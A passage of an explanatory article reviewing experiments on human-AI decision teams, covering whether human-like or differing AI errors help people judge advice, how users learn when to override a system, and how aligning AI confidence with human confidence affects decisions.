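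Another 596 people answered each question, saw the advice, and could change their answer. They got feedback on the first 25 questions but not on the last 25, when they won or lost 10 cents per answer.

| | Human-like aid | Anti human-like aid |
|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicted the person's first answer | 26% | 57% |
| Person accepted contradicting advice | 43% | 26% |
| Accepted it when it was right | 47% | 36% |
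| Accepted it when it was wrong | 34% | 12% |

The last two rows follow from the coefficients of the researchers' regression. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that similarity did not help people tell good advice from bad. The figures suggest that people were actually better at this when the aid was unlike them, since the gap between accepting right and wrong advice was almost twice as large with the anti human-like aids.

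A likely reason is that these aids made their mistakes on easy questions, where people were sure of their own answers and could reject bad advice without knowing anything about the aid. Similarly, an overseer who sees a model's answer can recognize an absurd error, even one that nobody could have predicted, but can't recognize an error that they would have made themselves.

People's final answers were slightly more accurate with the anti human-like aids, a difference that was only just significant. Yet they rated the human-like aids 0.6 points more predictable on a five-point scale and thought them about six points more accurate, although both kinds were equally accurate. Nobody tested whether people could actually predict the advice. In *HIVE*, people also showed misplaced confidence, believing more than half of the wrong predictions they saw.

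These aids were extreme cases, and real models' errors will fall between them. Only the age task used images, and people accepted contradicting advice less often there than on the crime task.

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026) compared sources of advice instead of patterns of error. People judged whether faces were real or synthetic, with guidance that supposedly came from an AI system or a person. They followed correct guidance more often than incorrect guidance, whatever its supposed source, but people with more favourable attitudes to AI did worse at the task. This is a reason for caution if human-like errors make people think better of a model, as they did in the 2022 experiment. However, the correlation does not show that favourable attitudes caused the worse performance.

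### Errors that people can foresee

One objection to the argument for different errors is that errors a person can foresee may be more useful than errors that are merely different, because the results in the first table all depend on how often the person picks the right answer when the person and the model disagree.

The same table shows that a person who shares 12 errors with the model and picks correctly in 90% of their disagreements gets 86.4 answers right. With four shared errors, picking correctly in 70% of the disagreements gives the same score. So a model that shares more errors with its user can still lead to more right answers, but only if the user is much better at judging which of them is right when they disagree.

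Predicting when a model will fail can also help people correct errors they share with it, if they have another way to check the answer. Someone who knows that a model fails on night-time photographs can look longer or ask a colleague, even when their own first answer matches the model's.

In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn when to override a system. Online workers watched objects pass along an imaginary assembly line while a system called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Accepting a correct judgment earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could instead press a button to compute the right answer, but they earned nothing for doing so. Accepting therefore earned more on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

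The researchers chose the true rule for defects at random, so workers could not become experts at the task. Workers could score well only by learning where Marvin failed. Its errors followed a rule about visible features, such as "small circles". The researchers assigned 25 workers to each condition, and they left the lowest-scoring quarter out of the analysis.

Workers' choices improved with practice. One worker, whose version of Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to override it on the red ones, then on the blue ones, and made most of their mistakes in about the first 45 rounds. Workers earned more when a single combination of features described Marvin's errors than when it took two. They generally earned less when the objects had more features.

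How consistently Marvin's errors followed the rule also mattered. The share of workers who chose correctly still rose over time when Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and was always right on the rest. That share stayed near 50% when Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't.

The payoffs may partly explain that last result. When Marvin made errors on 15% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its judgment on those objects earned only one cent on average, compared with four cents when it was always right. Workers had little to gain from learning the rule, and each wrong judgment they accepted cost them 16 cents.

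This experiment varied how simple and regular the system's errors were, not how closely they resembled human errors. People learned to work with a system that failed on small circles, though that is not a human-like way to fail. The objects were also far simpler than photographs, which have many more features. A vision model's failures may follow no rule that a person could put into words.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a similar benefit in a strategy game. The researchers planted failures in the AI. For example, it failed when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the AI better made better choices about when to use it. They could also prevent failures, for example by drawing enemies out of that corner.

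However, people do not always notice when a model's errors follow a pattern. In three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants received advice that was systematically wrong about one kind of stimulus. They made more errors than people without advice, and kept misclassifying that stimulus after the advice stopped. Marvin's users saw the result of every choice and were penalized for mistakes, which probably made the pattern much easier to notice.

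Explanations do not reliably help people predict what a model will do either. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe an experiment in which three popular explanation methods failed to improve fraud analysts' decisions. In another experiment, on matching documents, highlighted text made people more confident but worsened their decisions. Neither task used images. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users directly how a system performs on particular groups of cases, so they would not have to work out the pattern themselves.

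Whether human-like errors are safer also depends on how closely people check. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) argues that a system should be most accurate where its user is likely to trust it. If people accept a model's answers on easy-looking pictures without checking, it is better for the model to fail on hard ones, as people do. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues make a related point about the worst case, in which a person picks the wrong answer every time they disagree with the model. That person is right only on the images that both got right. In the first table, that is 80 images when all errors are shared and 60 when none are. Human-like errors therefore limit the damage from bad judgment, though people who judge well can gain more from a model whose errors differ from their own.

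Changing a model can also undo what its users have learned about it. Bansal and colleagues cite one of their earlier experiments, in which a more accurate update could hurt the team's performance because the new version failed in cases where users had come to trust the old one. Harmonizing a model that people already use would carry the same risk.

*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper on teams of people and AI systems, notes that little earlier research has compared different error patterns. None of the experiments described here tested radiologists or drivers, for whom missing an error can be far more serious than losing 16 cents.

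### Confidence as a guide

Confidence can also help decide between a person's answer and a model's. When Steyvers and colleagues added both confidence ratings to a statistical model that already corrected for typical errors, the accuracy of human-model pairs rose from 90.1% to 93.3% on the least noisy pictures and from 67.4% to 74.8% on the noisiest. People have to weigh the two ratings in their heads, however, and human and model confidence may not be comparable.

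Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, studied this with a card game. A player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and rated their confidence that it was red from 0 to 100. The player then saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the card was red and could revise the guess. Players won or lost a point in each of the 24 rounds.

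What they aligned was the AI's confidence with the player's. Confidence is aligned in this sense if red never becomes less likely when both become surer of red. The researchers measured the largest violation:

alignment error = max [P(red | a, h) − P(red | a′, h′)], over all a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

Here a and a′ are two levels of the AI's confidence in red, and h and h′ are two levels of the player's. If red is more likely on rounds where the AI and the player are both less confident in it, no sensible way of weighing their confidence levels can always lead to the best guess.

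Of the study's 703 participants, 302 supplied data for adjusting the AI and 401 played in four groups. Three groups had the same AI, whose estimates were accurate on average, but saw differently biased samples of cards. This produced alignment errors of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.20. The fourth group saw the same kind of samples as the least aligned group, but with adjusted AI estimates that reduced the error from 0.20 to 0.12.

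The researchers scored a guess as right if it named the more common colour in the pile. Players in the two better aligned groups corrected a wrong first guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group, but they kept a right first guess one or two points less often.

The 15-point gain is hard to attribute to the AI's confidence alone, because the groups also saw different cards. In the least aligned group, the samples were skewed towards the AI's estimate, so players misled by their sample were more likely to have an AI that agreed with them. Players' first guesses differed from the AI's more often in the better aligned groups, so the result fits the argument that people benefit from advice that differs from their own view.

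The fourth group provides a cleaner test because only the AI's estimates changed. The gain in that group was two points whether the first guess was right or wrong, though the evidence for a gain was weak when the first guess was wrong.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) reused these data in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* to ask whether alignment makes it easier to learn when to rely on an AI. Four levels of human confidence and 13 levels of AI confidence make 52 combinations, and a learner might have to discover the best choice for each one separately. With perfect alignment, it is enough to learn four cut-offs in AI confidence, one for each level of the person's own confidence, above which the best guess is always red.

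The paper proves that alignment reduces a learner's loss compared with the best policy. Let H be the number of human confidence levels, B the number of AI confidence levels, and T the number of decisions. Without alignment, the loss can grow at least as fast as √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a learner can keep it to the order of √(H × T × log T), regardless of B.

The researchers then ran simulated learners on the card-game data and on 15,063 predictions by 471 people in four other tasks. Two of these were image tasks, in which people named the period of a painting or the city in a photograph. Learners that looked for cut-offs did better in every card-game group and in three of the four tasks, including both image tasks. The exception was guessing people's income from census data, where the chance of a high income did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence.

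No new participants took part, so it remains open whether people learn as these programs do. The cut-offs also helped in the least aligned card-game group, because they don't require full alignment, only that at a given level of human confidence, the outcome becomes more likely as the AI's confidence rises. Developers can improve the fit between human and AI confidence by adjusting a finished model's confidence estimates, as in the card game's fourth group, without retraining the model to use the image regions that people use.
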